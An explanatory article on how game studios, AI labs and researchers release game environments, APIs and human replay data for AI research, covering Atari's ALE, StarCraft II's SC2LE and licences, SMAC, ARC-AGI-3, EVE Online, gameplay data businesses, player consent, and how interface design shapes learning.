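# Open release of game environments, APIs and human replay data for AI research

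## Games as research environments and how agents learn in them

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used games to develop and test programs for decades, starting with board and card games such as checkers, chess and poker, and later video games. Researchers can program chess from its rulebook, but a commercial video game is harder to use because its rules are inside compiled software that a company owns and that is designed for a person with a controller. Research on video games therefore depends on someone adapting a game so that other programs can play it, and sharing the result with other researchers.

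Game studios, AI laboratories, universities and volunteers have all released game materials for AI research. A full release has three parts: the game in a form that runs on research computers, a set of commands that lets another program play it, and records of how people played. Many releases have only one or two of these. The usefulness of each part depends on how an AI system learns the game.

### The loop, played out in Breakout

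Breakout is a simple video game for the Atari 2600 home console. The player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top of the screen. Each brick earns points according to its colour, and the player has five lives. To a researcher, the game is an *environment*, a program in which an AI system, called the *agent*, chooses actions. The environment returns what the agent observes and how well it does.

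The agent and the environment take turns. The environment returns an *observation*, which in Breakout is the screen image, 210 rows of 160 coloured pixels. The agent picks one action from its *action space*, the set of actions open to it. The reference documentation, Farama Foundation's *Breakout*, lists four: do nothing, fire, right and left. The environment then advances the game and returns the next image and a *reward*, which in Breakout is the number of points just scored. This repeats until the game ends. The example in PyPI's *ale-py*, the page for the current Python package of Atari games, resets the game and then repeats a few lines of code that get an action from the agent, pass it to a function named `step`, and read back the observation, the reward and a flag for whether the game is over.

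The agent receives no explanation of the game in this loop, which can cause problems a human player would never notice. Breakout does not serve the ball until the player presses fire, and it waits for another press after every lost life. An agent that keeps choosing "do nothing" earns no reward, and the game never ends. The Farama Foundation notes that many researchers get round this with a small piece of code that presses fire for the agent.

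A single image also cannot show motion, such as which way the ball is travelling in Breakout. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving their agent the last four frames at once. They worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, and their agent is the standard example of learning from the loop.

### Three ways to learn

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. The agent plays, collects rewards, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more. More precisely, it tries to maximise the *return* from each moment $t$ onward,

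$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'},$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step at which the game ends, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes points now count for more than points later. The difficulty is delay. In Breakout the brick breaks some time after the paddle movement that sent the ball towards it, and in other games the gap can run to thousands of steps.

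The agent that Mnih and colleagues built, a deep Q-network or DQN, copes with the delay by estimating a quantity $Q^*(s,a)$: the return to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. This quantity obeys an identity, the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right],$$

in which $s'$ is the situation that follows. So after every single step the agent has something to learn from. It compares its old estimate with the reward it just received plus its discounted estimate for the best next action, and a training step moves the first towards the second. Value thus spreads backwards, from the moment the brick breaks to the paddle movement that caused it. The agent begins by acting entirely at random, and over the first million frames the share of random moves falls to one in ten. With the same network design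 and settings throughout, DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the seven Atari games the team tried and a human expert on three.

*Behaviour cloning* trains an agent to copy the actions in recorded play. In a recording of a person playing Breakout, for example, each frame provides the image on the screen and the button the person pressed. A neural network can learn to predict the button from the image, much as it would learn to label photographs, and the agent then plays by pressing the button it predicts. This training needs no reward, and it avoids the fire-button problem because any recording of a real game includes the press. But the network also copies the person's mistakes, and it has little data to guide it once its own errors lead to positions the person never reached.

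*Offline RL* also trains on a fixed dataset, with no new play, but it uses the rewards. The dataset includes the points scored after each move, and the agent tries to work out which moves led to higher scores. In principle it can become better than the player who made the recording. But if it overrates a move that nobody in the data made, it can't discover the mistake by trying the move in a game. DQN is similar to offline RL, except that it keeps playing while it trains. It stores each step (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory of the most recent million frames and trains on random samples from that memory. Because it keeps playing, the memory fills with the results of its current behaviour. If it stopped playing and trained only on the steps already stored, it would be doing offline RL. Researchers call DQN's technique "experience replay", but a *replay* in the gaming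 sense is a stored record of one played game from which software can reconstruct that game.

### Environment, interface and play data

An *application programming interface*, or API, is the set of commands another program uses to read a game's state and play it. With an environment and an API, an agent can act, observe the result and begin reinforcement learning without any data from people. Human play data gives the agent a starting point in games where acting at random would almost never earn a reward. The data can also be useful without an environment or an API, but only to a limited extent.

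StarCraft shows how replays and an API support different kinds of research, because researchers had its replays before its API. It is a strategy game from the American studio Blizzard Entertainment in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time rather than in turns. Anybody could buy the game, and its players left behind large numbers of replays. According to Game Developer's *A Brief History of RTS AI Research*, Hsieh and Sun mined thousands of these in 2008 to predict which buildings and units a player was producing. The API that let a program act on such predictions in its own games, and so test whether they helped it win, appeared a year later.

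Human replay data provides examples of skilled play, the API lets an agent act in the game, and the environment determines the results of its actions. An agent can be trained by behaviour cloning on the data alone, but testing whether it plays well also requires the API and the environment.

### The Atari release that others copied

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface to Atari 2600 games, became the model for later releases. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built it on Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. ALE sends joystick movements to Stella and returns the screen, the contents of the console's memory, or both. The full action space consists of the 18 actions a player can take with an Atari joystick.

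The most useful component of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is probably a thin layer on top of the emulator that picks out the score and detects the end of the game. Atari games display their scores in many different ways. Once ALE has found the score in each game, the reward is the change in score from one frame to the next, so dozens of unrelated games become problems of the same form. ALE can also save the console's state and return to it later, so an agent can try a move, see what follows, and go back. This makes ALE useful for research on planning as well as learning.

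Bellemare and colleagues wanted to test generality. A program that plays one game well may rely on knowledge of that game that its programmers wrote into it. ALE's games came from many designers who made them for human customers and had no interest in AI, so an agent that learns many of them without special preparation has shown a more general ability. For the same reason, the team adjusted its methods on five games and then tested them on fifty others.

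ALE thereby became a *benchmark*, a fixed task with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. *Arcade Learning Environment*, the project page from Amii, the Canadian institute behind ALE, offers the software to "researchers and hobbyists alike" and describes the games as hard enough to challenge an agent yet simple enough to allow progress. DeepMind used ALE early on for its famous DQN agent. ALE has also lasted longer than research software often does. Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* record a new version on 29 May 2026 that can run in a web browser, and the package now covers more than 100 games.

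### From Brood War to ARC-AGI-3

The Brood War API (BWAPI), which dates from 2009, before ALE, gave programs control of StarCraft: Brood War, the expanded version of the original game. Its developers reverse engineered the game without Blizzard's help, and BWAPI works by reading and writing the running program's memory (Churchill, 2016, *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*). BWAPI's documentation calls it a third-party "hack" that violates the game's licence agreement. By default, it hides from a bot whatever the game would hide from a human player, so the bot has to scout for its opponent.

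The first competition followed quickly, in 2010. It drew 26 entrants, and its organiser, Ben Weber, started each game by hand on two laptops. The University of Alberta took over the next year, with software that ran 2,340 games in the time the main 2010 tournament had needed for about 60. The university also required every entrant to publish source code. Churchill, who ran the event with Michael Buro, gives three reasons: newcomers could start from an existing bot, cheating would be easier to spot, and each year's field ought to be at least as strong as the last.

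After ALE, DeepMind and Blizzard announced on 4 November 2016 that they would open StarCraft II, the sequel to StarCraft, to AI researchers everywhere. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, credited the Brood War community's efforts and said that this time researchers would have direct support from the studio. DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment (SC2LE) in August 2017. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, describe a version of the game for Linux, the operating system most research computers use; an API; PySC2, a layer of Python code that turns the API into the familiar agent-environment loop; seven small practice tasks; and a large set of replays from human players.

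Standard RL agents reached roughly a novice's level on the practice tasks and made no significant progress on the full game. Vinyals and colleagues published these poor first results as a reason to take up the problem, arguing that the field needed environments too hard for its current methods.

Two years later, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Oxford, used SC2LE to build a smaller benchmark called SMAC. They described it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019). SMAC leaves out StarCraft's economy and base-building and keeps the fighting. Every soldier on one side is a separate agent that observes only its own surroundings, and the team must beat an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The benchmark has 14 such battles, including one between five marines and six. Researchers studying cooperation between agents had mostly been inventing a new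 toy problem for each paper, which made their results hard to compare. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted to give them a common benchmark, as ALE had done for research on single agents, and write that they aim to "follow this successful model".

ARC-AGI-3, the most recent entry, departs from that model in several ways. It is a set of 135 small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine intelligence. The foundation released a toolkit with an open-source game engine and three games on 29 January 2026. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes the full launch on 25 March. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) specifies that the agent observes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The agent gets no instructions or stated goal, so it must work out what winning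 means without the running score that an agent receives in Breakout.

The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 and keeps the other 110 private so that developers cannot prepare their systems for the games used for scoring. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* offers 342 step-by-step human replays of the published games, from a study in which paid members of the general public played each game for the first time.

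### Six claimed advantages of games

All of this work rests on a belief that games are good places to do AI research. Vinyals and colleagues gave the case for it in the SC2LE paper as a list of six advantages:

1. Games have clear objectives. There is a score or a winner, so researchers need not argue about whether an agent did well.
2. They produce rich streams of observations, which suits deep neural networks.
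3. Outsiders set the difficulty. A game's designers made it hard and interesting for people, and researchers therefore cannot shape the challenge to fit their own algorithm.
4. Everyone gets an identical copy. The same game with the same interface and the same rules of behaviour should run anywhere, so one group can hand another exactly the problem it worked on.
5. Some games have a pool of keen human players, which lets researchers measure an agent against highly skilled people. StarCraft had two decades of professional competition behind it.
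6. Games are simulations, so researchers can control them precisely and run them at scale.

The team did not test these claims. They appear in a review of earlier work, where the main example is ALE, which the team calls "an incredible boon" to AI research because scores on it can be compared across publications. The fourth and sixth claims depend partly on engineering, and a release can fall short on either. The third fits the releases least well. It holds for the full game of StarCraft II, which Blizzard designed to sell to players. It does not obviously hold for the seven practice tasks in SC2LE or for SMAC's battles, since researchers designed those. It does not hold for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation set up its own studio to write every game. As a substitute, the foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two of them finished.

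## What counts as an open release

Researchers call both the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and the StarCraft II release "open", but the two offer different kinds of access. Anyone can read and change ALE's code, although other companies own the games it runs. Blizzard lets anyone who accepts its terms run StarCraft II, but does not release the game's source code.

Six questions cover most of the differences between releases:

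- Can researchers read and change the source code? If so, they can fix its faults, make it faster and keep it running after its owner loses interest.
- If the code is closed, can they at least run the program for free? That is enough for most reinforcement learning, which needs the game's observations and rewards but not its code.
- Can anyone download the data, such as human replays, and all of it?
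- What do the licence terms allow? They may limit the purpose, forbid commercial use or let the owner withdraw permission later.
- May researchers publish what they make and pass it on, including modified environments, processed datasets and trained agents?
- Does anyone maintain the release?

"Open" also has a stricter meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source, requires a licence to allow redistribution and use for any purpose. Very few game releases meet that standard in every part. A looser test suits research better. Under this test, a release is open if researchers with no contacts at the studio can get the material, run an experiment and publish it, and others without contacts can repeat it.

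### StarCraft II's two licences

Blizzard's 2017 StarCraft II release came in several parts, under different terms. Blizzard's *The StarCraft II API Has Arrived* lists the parts. According to Blizzard's *s2client-proto*, the API's code repository, anyone who types the password "iagreetotheeula" to unlock the research files accepts a special licence.

| Part | What a researcher gets | Terms |
|---|---|---|
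| PySC2, the API library and the protocol definitions | Source code | Open source |
| Linux version of the game, maps and replay packs | Password-protected files; the game is a closed program | AI and Machine Learning License, on top of the user agreement |
| Ordinary Windows and Mac game | A closed program that supports the API | User agreement |

Blizzard's user agreement alone would rule out nearly all AI research. The March 2024 revision (Blizzard, 2024) licenses the company's games for personal, non-commercial entertainment. It forbids bots that Blizzard has not authorised, software that "mines" information from the platform, and any attempt to decompile a game or derive its source code. It also claims ownership of all data that the platform generates and specifically lists replays, so under these terms even a replay of a player's own match belongs to Blizzard.

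The AI licence lifts some of these bans. *Datasheet* (Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2022), which documents a collection of StarCraft II tournament games, reproduces the licence's text. The licence covers "AI testing, machine learning, and related research only", and for that purpose it allows automated play and data mining. It does not require a Blizzard account and is open to organisations, whereas the user agreement lets only individuals open accounts. A company may use data it derives from the software in its own AI programs for internal purposes, even if it hopes to make money eventually, but it may not otherwise exploit the game commercially.

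A university or a start-up can train an agent on StarCraft II at no charge, but it is less clear what it can do with the material afterwards. The licence gives no right to distribute unauthorised derivative works, and because a researcher can't sublicense the software, a colleague who wants it must accept the terms separately. Blizzard's ownership section still applies in full. It seems to extend to data that researchers generate with the software, although a word is missing from the relevant sentence in the 2022 copy. The licence doesn't expressly permit anyone to share a dataset made from replays, but Białecki and colleagues share one, telling users that Blizzard owns the intellectual property and advising them to consult both agreements. For the raw replay files, Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues write in *SC2ReSet* that the user agreement applies and that the AI licence may apply "in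 special cases", which they don't define.

The licence is also revocable, and it has not been kept consistent with the user agreement. It suspends numbered clauses of that agreement, but the numbers in the 2022 copy of the licence don't match the 2024 agreement. For example, the licence suspends clause 1.C.iv to allow data mining, but in the 2024 agreement that clause covers esports events. Data mining is now in clause 1.C.vi, which the licence suspends under the heading "Matchmaking". The headings make the intention clear enough that a dispute seems unlikely.

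Software maintenance has had similar problems. Blizzard promised in 2017 to keep releasing replay packs. In June 2019, the development version of a Python library for StarCraft II bots did not work properly with the Linux version of the game, which was behind the Windows version. In *Headless Linux version broken on "develop" branch*, the commenter jaens (2019) saw no progress from Blizzard and assumed that the delay was holding up the library's next stable release. That November, another user asked in Blizzard's repository how to get the data for an update that Windows players already had, and the issue is listed as open. Meanwhile, the game has kept changing. PC Gamer's *StarCraft 2 development ended 6 years ago* reported that Blizzard had cut the number of workers each player starts with from 12 to eight. Opening moves that an agent learned from older replays would be out of date.

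StarCraft II still counts as an open release for most experiments, because newcomers can download the game and the replays without asking anyone. It is weaker on the right to share derived data, and Blizzard has not promised that its permission will last.

### Atari's game files and Cicero's conversations

No studio released the Atari games for research. Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) on an emulator, which needs a ROM, a file with the contents of the cartridge, for each game. Atari, Activision and other publishers made those cartridges. ALE's open-source licence covers the interface and the emulator, but it can't grant rights to the games. United States copyright in a company's work from 1978, such as the console version of Breakout, lasts 95 years, until the 2070s.

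For several years, the usual installer for Atari ROMs asked users to declare that they owned a licence before it would download the files. Probably few of the people who agreed owned the fifty-odd cartridges. Since 2024, the standard Python package has included the ROMs. This makes an Atari experiment about as easy to repeat as any in the field, but the legal basis appears to be that publishers tolerate the practice. The written terms of Blizzard's licence are more restrictive, but they give researchers the owner's permission.

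Meta published the code and trained models for Cicero, a Diplomacy agent it announced in November 2022, but left the dataset of human games out of the public release. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private conversations, and Cicero negotiates with people in written English. The human games were played on the website webDiplomacy.net, and more than 40,000 of them included the players' messages. Meta asked researchers who wanted the dataset to apply with a proposal.

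Anyone can therefore run Cicero and study how it plays, but retraining it on the same human games requires approval. A reasonable argument for the restriction is that players wrote their Diplomacy messages to one opponent at a time and probably did not expect the rest of the world to read them, whereas a record of joystick movements reveals little about the player.

### EVE Online and access by agreement

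Google DeepMind's current work on EVE Online gives outsiders no access. EVE is a space game, launched in 2003, in which thousands of players share one universe and run its economy, alliances and wars. Its Icelandic developer, formerly CCP Games, became independent in May 2026 as Fenris Creations, and Google took a minority stake. DeepMind has a separate research agreement with the studio, according to Ashurst, the law firm that advised on both. Some press reports treat the investment and the research as one deal with DeepMind.

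*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes DeepMind's plan to begin research on an offline copy of EVE Online. The research then moves to EVE Frontier, a related game with programmable structures, to study how people and agents can share a world. The partners would consider bringing agents to EVE Online itself only once the agents are mature. DeepMind wants to study problems that short games can't pose, such as remembering events over long periods, planning weeks or months ahead, and learning new skills without losing old ones. Moufarek and Bolton announce no public interface, dataset or way for other laboratories to check the results.

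Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, said in its headline that DeepMind would train AI on player actions. The parties' own statements don't support that. Fenris barely mentioned AI when it announced its independence, as 9to5Google noted, and promised only a research programme on intelligence in "complex, dynamic, player-driven systems". Moufarek and Bolton do not mention training on recorded play. They do describe one product that draws on players' words, Aura Guidance, a help system for new pilots that uses Google's Gemini models and real questions and answers from the game's Rookie Help channel, but this is very different from learning to play by studying players' fleets. Still, an offline copy could come with years of activity logs, and neither company has ruled out using them, so the headline is unconfirmed but not disproved.

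Moufarek and Bolton also describe an agent for which technical openness hardly matters. SIMA 2 watches the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse, so it needs no API or source code. In principle, DeepMind could buy a game and start. DeepMind still works with studios, and thanks the makers of 16 games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Satisfactory. Moufarek and Bolton write that research with games "requires deep partnership with game developers". If agents of this type become the norm, a studio's permission may matter more than its API, and a small university group is less likely than DeepMind to get permission for that many games.

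### Gameplay as a private asset

General Intuition, an AI company, bases its business on gameplay recordings. Its sister company Medal runs an app that players use to record and share clips of their games. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million monthly players and is on course for three billion uploaded clips a year. In *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation*, Takahashi (2026) quotes the chief executive, Pim de Witte, as saying that the clips are valuable because they come with labels for the player's actions. Behaviour cloning needs this pairing of images and button presses, which ordinary gameplay video on the internet lacks.

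General Intuition is unlikely to release its gaming video publicly. Dina (2026), in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data*, reports that the company turned down a $500 million offer for the video from OpenAI. General Intuition raised $220 million in September 2026 at a valuation of $6.2 billion. Takahashi dates the previous round, at a valuation of $2.3 billion, to June. Mobilegamer.biz dates it to January, but Dina described a round still in progress on 18 June.

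The same company, General Intuition, has nevertheless made an open release with the French AI laboratory Kyutai. *Rocket Science* is a dataset of matches in Rocket League, Epic Games' car football game. The recordings align video with keyboard actions, game events and game state for all four players. Bots played every match, so the dataset contains no data from human players. The two organizations used such recordings to train MIRA, a model that generates a playable imitation of the game frame by frame. According to i-SCOOP, they trained it on 10,000 hours of recordings.

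Anyone who accepts the terms can download Rocket Science, but commercial use of Rocket League content needs separate permission from Epic. The licence also applies to whatever people build from the data. Alakazam, a company that reproduced MIRA, concluded in its *Model Card for MIRA Mini PSD* that its own model inherited the dataset's licence, which requires attribution, forbids commercial use and obliges others to share adaptations on the same terms. The release meets the needs of research, since an outside group was able to repeat the work. The company behind the release shared synthetic play but kept the human play, which is harder to replace.

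### Rebuilding a game without its owner

Researchers who can't get a game's source code can sometimes write their own version. SMAC was a good candidate because its small battles use only a fraction of StarCraft II. In *SMAClite*, Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) objected that SMAC users still had to download about 3.7 gigabytes, keep the whole game running during training, and learn Blizzard's map editor to change a battle. They wrote an open-source replacement in Python without seeing Blizzard's code, relying on their knowledge of the game, the fan-written encyclopaedia Liquipedia, and trial and error.

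Movement was one of the harder parts. Units in StarCraft II step aside for one another, and skilled players use this to block or surround an enemy. Michalski and colleagues couldn't see how Blizzard implements this, so they used a published method called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. If units $A$ and $B$ are about to collide, the method finds $\mathbf{u}$, the smallest change to their relative velocity $\mathbf{v}_A - \mathbf{v}_B$ that keeps them apart for at least a time $\tau$. Unit $A$ makes half the change, $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}$, on the assumption that $B$ will make the other half. Each neighbour rules out some velocities in this way, and the unit takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

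SMAClite keeps SMAC's actions, observations and rewards, so existing code needs few changes. The team trained nine standard algorithms on SMAClite, and they earned similar returns to those on SMAC and ranked in the same order. Training on SMAClite also improved agents' returns in SMAC, without any further training there. These results suggest that the two require similar skills, and SMAClite runs faster and uses less memory. However, SMAClite's terrain is simpler, and the team had to guess some of the rules enemy units use to choose targets, so an exact score on one can't replace a score on the other.

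SMAClite is fairly safe legally, because copyright generally protects a game's code and artwork but not its rules. BWAPI, the older interface to Brood War, was riskier because it attached to Blizzard's running program in breach of the licence.

Decompilation goes further and tries to recover the source code from the finished program. Teams of hobbyists used to spend years on a single game. In October 2026, 404 Media reported, in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, that people were now using AI to do the work. One of the hobby's main sites, decomp.dev, announced its closure on 15 October because AI had broken the community side of the work. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from the same month, the task suits AI agents partly because software can check the result against the original. An agent can propose source code, compile it, compare the output with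 the real game and try again until they match.

This could change research a lot, because source code would let people remove a game's graphics, run it faster than real time and add an API where the studio never provided one. The copyright position is much worse than SMAClite's, because code that compiles to the same program is in substance the owner's program in another form, and recovering it gives no right to publish it. European law and some American court decisions allow limited decompiling so that other software can work with a program, but releasing a complete rebuilt game goes well beyond that. Blizzard's user agreement also forbids decompiling, so doing it to the company's games could also breach a contract. A laboratory could perhaps use such a game quietly, but it would have trouble sharing the game, and others then couldn't repeat the experiment.

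### Why studios open their games, and why they refuse

Blizzard gave friendly, rather general reasons for its release. It acknowledged researchers' work on the original StarCraft and hoped that people would build tools to benefit both the AI and the StarCraft II communities. DeepMind's reasons were scientific. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) noted that outsiders had designed the game and that people play it well, two advantages that the SC2LE paper also lists. A studio that works with a laboratory today may also benefit directly. Moufarek and Bolton suggest computer-controlled characters that adapt to players, and agents that test each new version of a game for faults. Google also invested in Fenris.

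Studios seldom explain why they refuse a release, so their contracts are better evidence of their reasons. The most obvious worry is that people could use the same tools to cheat that researchers use to run agents. Blizzard's user agreement bans bots because they give some players an advantage over others, and the 2017 release supported matches between AIs offline, away from the public servers. The offline copy of EVE addresses the same worry by keeping agents out of the live game, where players have built up an economy over two decades and a few thousand agents playing nonstop could wreck it within days.

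Cost must be another reason. A release creates work with every update, as the stalled Linux version of StarCraft II showed, and the studio earns nothing from it. The newest reason is that recorded play is now worth money. In 2017 Blizzard could give away replays without much thought about who else might pay for them, but a studio that has read about General Intuition's valuation will probably consider that more carefully.

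### What players agreed to

Studios, laboratories and app companies negotiate over recordings that players made. The people recorded have usually agreed to some terms, but often only by accepting a long contract in order to play.

Blizzard released anonymised replays of ordinary ranked games, which its user agreement gave it the right to do. Tournament replays are harder to anonymise because professional players are easy to recognise. Białecki and colleagues acknowledge that readers could identify people in their dataset by nickname or tournament stage. They answer "Not applicable" on whether the players consented, because tournament organisers had already published the files. They also report that no ethics board reviewed the project. The harm is probably small, since these were public matches that the players wanted people to watch, but agreeing to let fans study a match does not clearly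 mean agreeing to let a company train on it.

Medal gives its users more of a choice. Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training* says the company may use uploaded clips and their metadata to develop automated systems while a setting called "AI Research and Development" is on. Users can turn the setting off at any time. Medal does not state there whether it is on by default, although "opt-out" suggests that it is, or what happens to models already trained on a clip. Medal's *Privacy Requests (DSAR)* offers further rights that depend on where the user lives, such as objecting to certain uses of personal data. Sacra's business analysis *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat* warns that General Intuition could lose the use of some of its data if regulators tighten the rules on consent.

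The default matters because most people never change a setting. The same issue has come up at Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site. 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI* warned that many streamers might never hear of the new option to refuse. Malwarebytes' *Twitch wants your content for Amazon AI training* adds that the setting allows training by default, and that the streamer's choice also applies to viewers who post in the chat. On Medal, the account that uploads a clip likewise controls the setting, so when a clip shows a team game, the uploader decides for the four or nine other players too.

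General Intuition pays adults to play particular games through a project called Nerve. A draft of the project's terms, the *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), discloses that the company records the video, every key press and, where its software captures them, voice and text chat. The company owns the recordings and keeps them indefinitely, even after a player deletes the account. Although players are paid to take part, the draft relies on the company's "legitimate interests" under European law, not on the players' consent, for training AI models. A player can object later, and the company will weigh the objection against those interests.

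## How the interface defines the problem

To turn a game into a research problem, someone has to decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how often it acts and what earns a reward. These decisions are built into the API and the code around it, and they can make the same task easy or nearly impossible for the same algorithm. The 2017 StarCraft II release, for example, came with two interfaces to the same game. One stays fairly close to what a person sees and does, while the other, called the *raw* interface, gives a program direct access to the units.

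### What an SC2LE agent sees

A person playing StarCraft II sees a 3D picture of part of the battlefield, with a small map of the whole battlefield in one corner. In the 2017 release, the API gives agents *feature layers* instead of this picture. These are grids of numbers that each describe one property of the scene. One layer shows the type of unit at each point, another shows the unit's owner, and others show health and whether the player can currently see that point. The agent gets one stack of layers for the screen and a coarser stack for the small map. It also gets the figures a player would read off the display, such as stocks of minerals and gas, and a list of the currently available commands.

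Feature layers remove most of the work of vision. An agent learning from the picture would have to discover that a certain patch of pixels is a marine, StarCraft's basic infantry soldier, and that the patch shrinks towards the top of the screen. In a feature layer, the marine is a number. The API also draws the layers from directly overhead, so every cell covers the same area of ground. This view doesn't quite match a player's, so some actions in human replays have no exact equivalent. Vinyals and colleagues checked that the game was still playable by playing it from the layers, and found that at 64 by 64 cells a person could still pick out and control a single small unit.

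### From a mouse drag to a function call

Suppose a player wants a group of marines to attack. The player presses the mouse button at one corner of the group, drags to the opposite corner and lets go, which selects every marine inside the rectangle. An SC2LE agent does this with one function:

`select_rect(select_add, (x1, y1), (x2, y2))`

The first argument of `select_rect` is 0 or 1 and determines whether the new units replace the current selection or join it. The other two are corners of the selection rectangle, in screen grid cells. If the marines stand between column 20, row 30 and column 35, row 42, the agent sends `[select_rect, [[0], [20, 30], [35, 42]]]`. PySC2 translates this into a request to the game, which selects the marines. On its next turn, the agent orders the attack with a separate function, which takes its own target point.

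SC2LE has about 300 such functions, which draw on 13 types of argument. They follow the human controls but combine or omit the physical steps. To move a unit, a person presses a key, perhaps holds shift to queue the order, and clicks on a destination. SC2LE merges these steps into one action. The agent also has no mouse pointer to move across the screen, so two clicks at opposite corners are no harder than two clicks side by side.

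Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017), in *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, put the number of possible actions at roughly 100 million on a screen of 84 by 84 cells, against about 10 in an Atari game. The rectangle accounts for nearly all of them. Each corner can be in any of $84^2 = 7{,}056$ cells, and with the two settings of the first argument this gives

$$2 \times 7{,}056^2 \approx 99.6 \text{ million}.$$

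Most of those are duplicates, since a player can draw the same rectangle starting from any of its four corners, and many different rectangles contain the same marines. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how hard the game is.

A neural network can't sensibly hold a separate probability for each of 100 million actions. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it can choose the parts of an action in order. If $a^0$ is the function and $a^1, \dots, a^L$ are its arguments, the probability of the whole action $a$ in situation $s$ is

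$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{l=0}^{L} \pi(a^l \mid a^{<l}, s),$$

where $a^{<l}$ stands for the parts already chosen. The team's first RL agents used a cruder version that picked every part independently. An agent of that kind chooses the second corner of a rectangle without taking account of where it put the first.

### The clock

In the team's RL experiments, the agent acts once every 8 game frames. StarCraft II runs at 22.4 frames a second at its faster speed, so the agent takes a little under three actions a second, which the team puts at about 180 a minute. People make between 30 and 300 actions a minute, and professionals often go above 500 in bursts. The agent therefore acts at roughly the pace of an intermediate player, although each of its actions lands exactly where it was aimed.

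The game also runs in *lock-step*, pausing after each step until the agent responds. A person has to think while the battle goes on, but an SC2LE agent can compute for as long as it needs. This changes which methods are worth trying. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, notes that in real time a frame lasts about 45 milliseconds and the game continues even if the agent misses it, which makes it hard to search through possible futures as chess programs do. In lock-step, the search could take an hour per move. A quick agent also doesn't have to wait for the clock. Vinyals and colleagues ran full-size maps at 200 to 700 frames a second on a single thread, more than ten times the normal speed.

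### The raw interface and the charge of "cheating"

The raw interface resembles Brood War's BWAPI. It gives the agent a list of all the units it can currently see anywhere on the map, with the type, owner, position and health of each. Enemy units that none of the agent's units can see stay hidden. The agent doesn't have to move a camera or draw a rectangle to select units. To attack with marines, it gives their identifiers and a target in a single action. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, says that each raw action can combine up to three ordinary ones: selecting units, choosing an ability and choosing a target.

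Vinyals and colleagues wrote in 2017 that using the raw interface counts as "cheating" in comparisons with humans. A human player sees full detail only within the camera's view and has to keep deciding where to look. Camera movements make up 43% of the actions in the human games the team studied. The raw interface removes the need to decide where to look and allows more precise orders than anyone could give with a mouse. The team did not object to other uses, and included the interface partly for people who write bots by hand. DeepMind later softened its position, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* describes the raw interface as designed to be as fair as possible, with no significant difference in information. One reason may be that the interface had changed. PySC2's documentation now describes a setting that limits raw data to what the current camera position would show.

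Liu tried to measure how much easier the raw interface makes learning. The agent had to play the opening of a game, producing as many workers as possible and constructing the buildings needed to support them. Liu counted the choices involved in one correct building order. With human-like actions, the agent must move the camera, select a worker and place the building, which gives about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ possible sequences. With raw actions there are 16.8 million possibilities. With *macro actions*, where a single command such as "build" covers all these steps, there are three. Liu then trained the same kind of agent on a simplified version of the task. Its results rose quickly within 100 games with raw actions, but stayed flat after 300 games with human-like actions.

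The direction of this result is believable, but the size of the gap isn't well established, because three hundred short games is very little training and Liu reports tuning settings only on the raw version. The number of possible actions is also a poor guide to how hard an interface is to learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which later reached the top league of human players, used raw actions and had about $10^{26}$ choices at each step, because it could give an order to any subset of its units. The human-like interface had only $10^8$, yet no agent had learned to play well with it. Raw actions are probably easier because each one is a complete order that refers to the game's own objects. To make a marine attack, an agent can refer to the marine directly instead of working out which grid cells it occupies.

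AlphaStar also provides evidence on the effect of the camera alone. DeepMind first beat two professionals with a version that saw the whole map, then trained another that had to move a camera. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the camera version was almost as strong on the company's internal leaderboard, though one of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, beat a prototype of it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that, among agents trained only to imitate people, those without a camera won 96% of their games against the built-in "Elite" opponent and those with one won 87%. So the camera makes agents weaker, but perhaps not by much.

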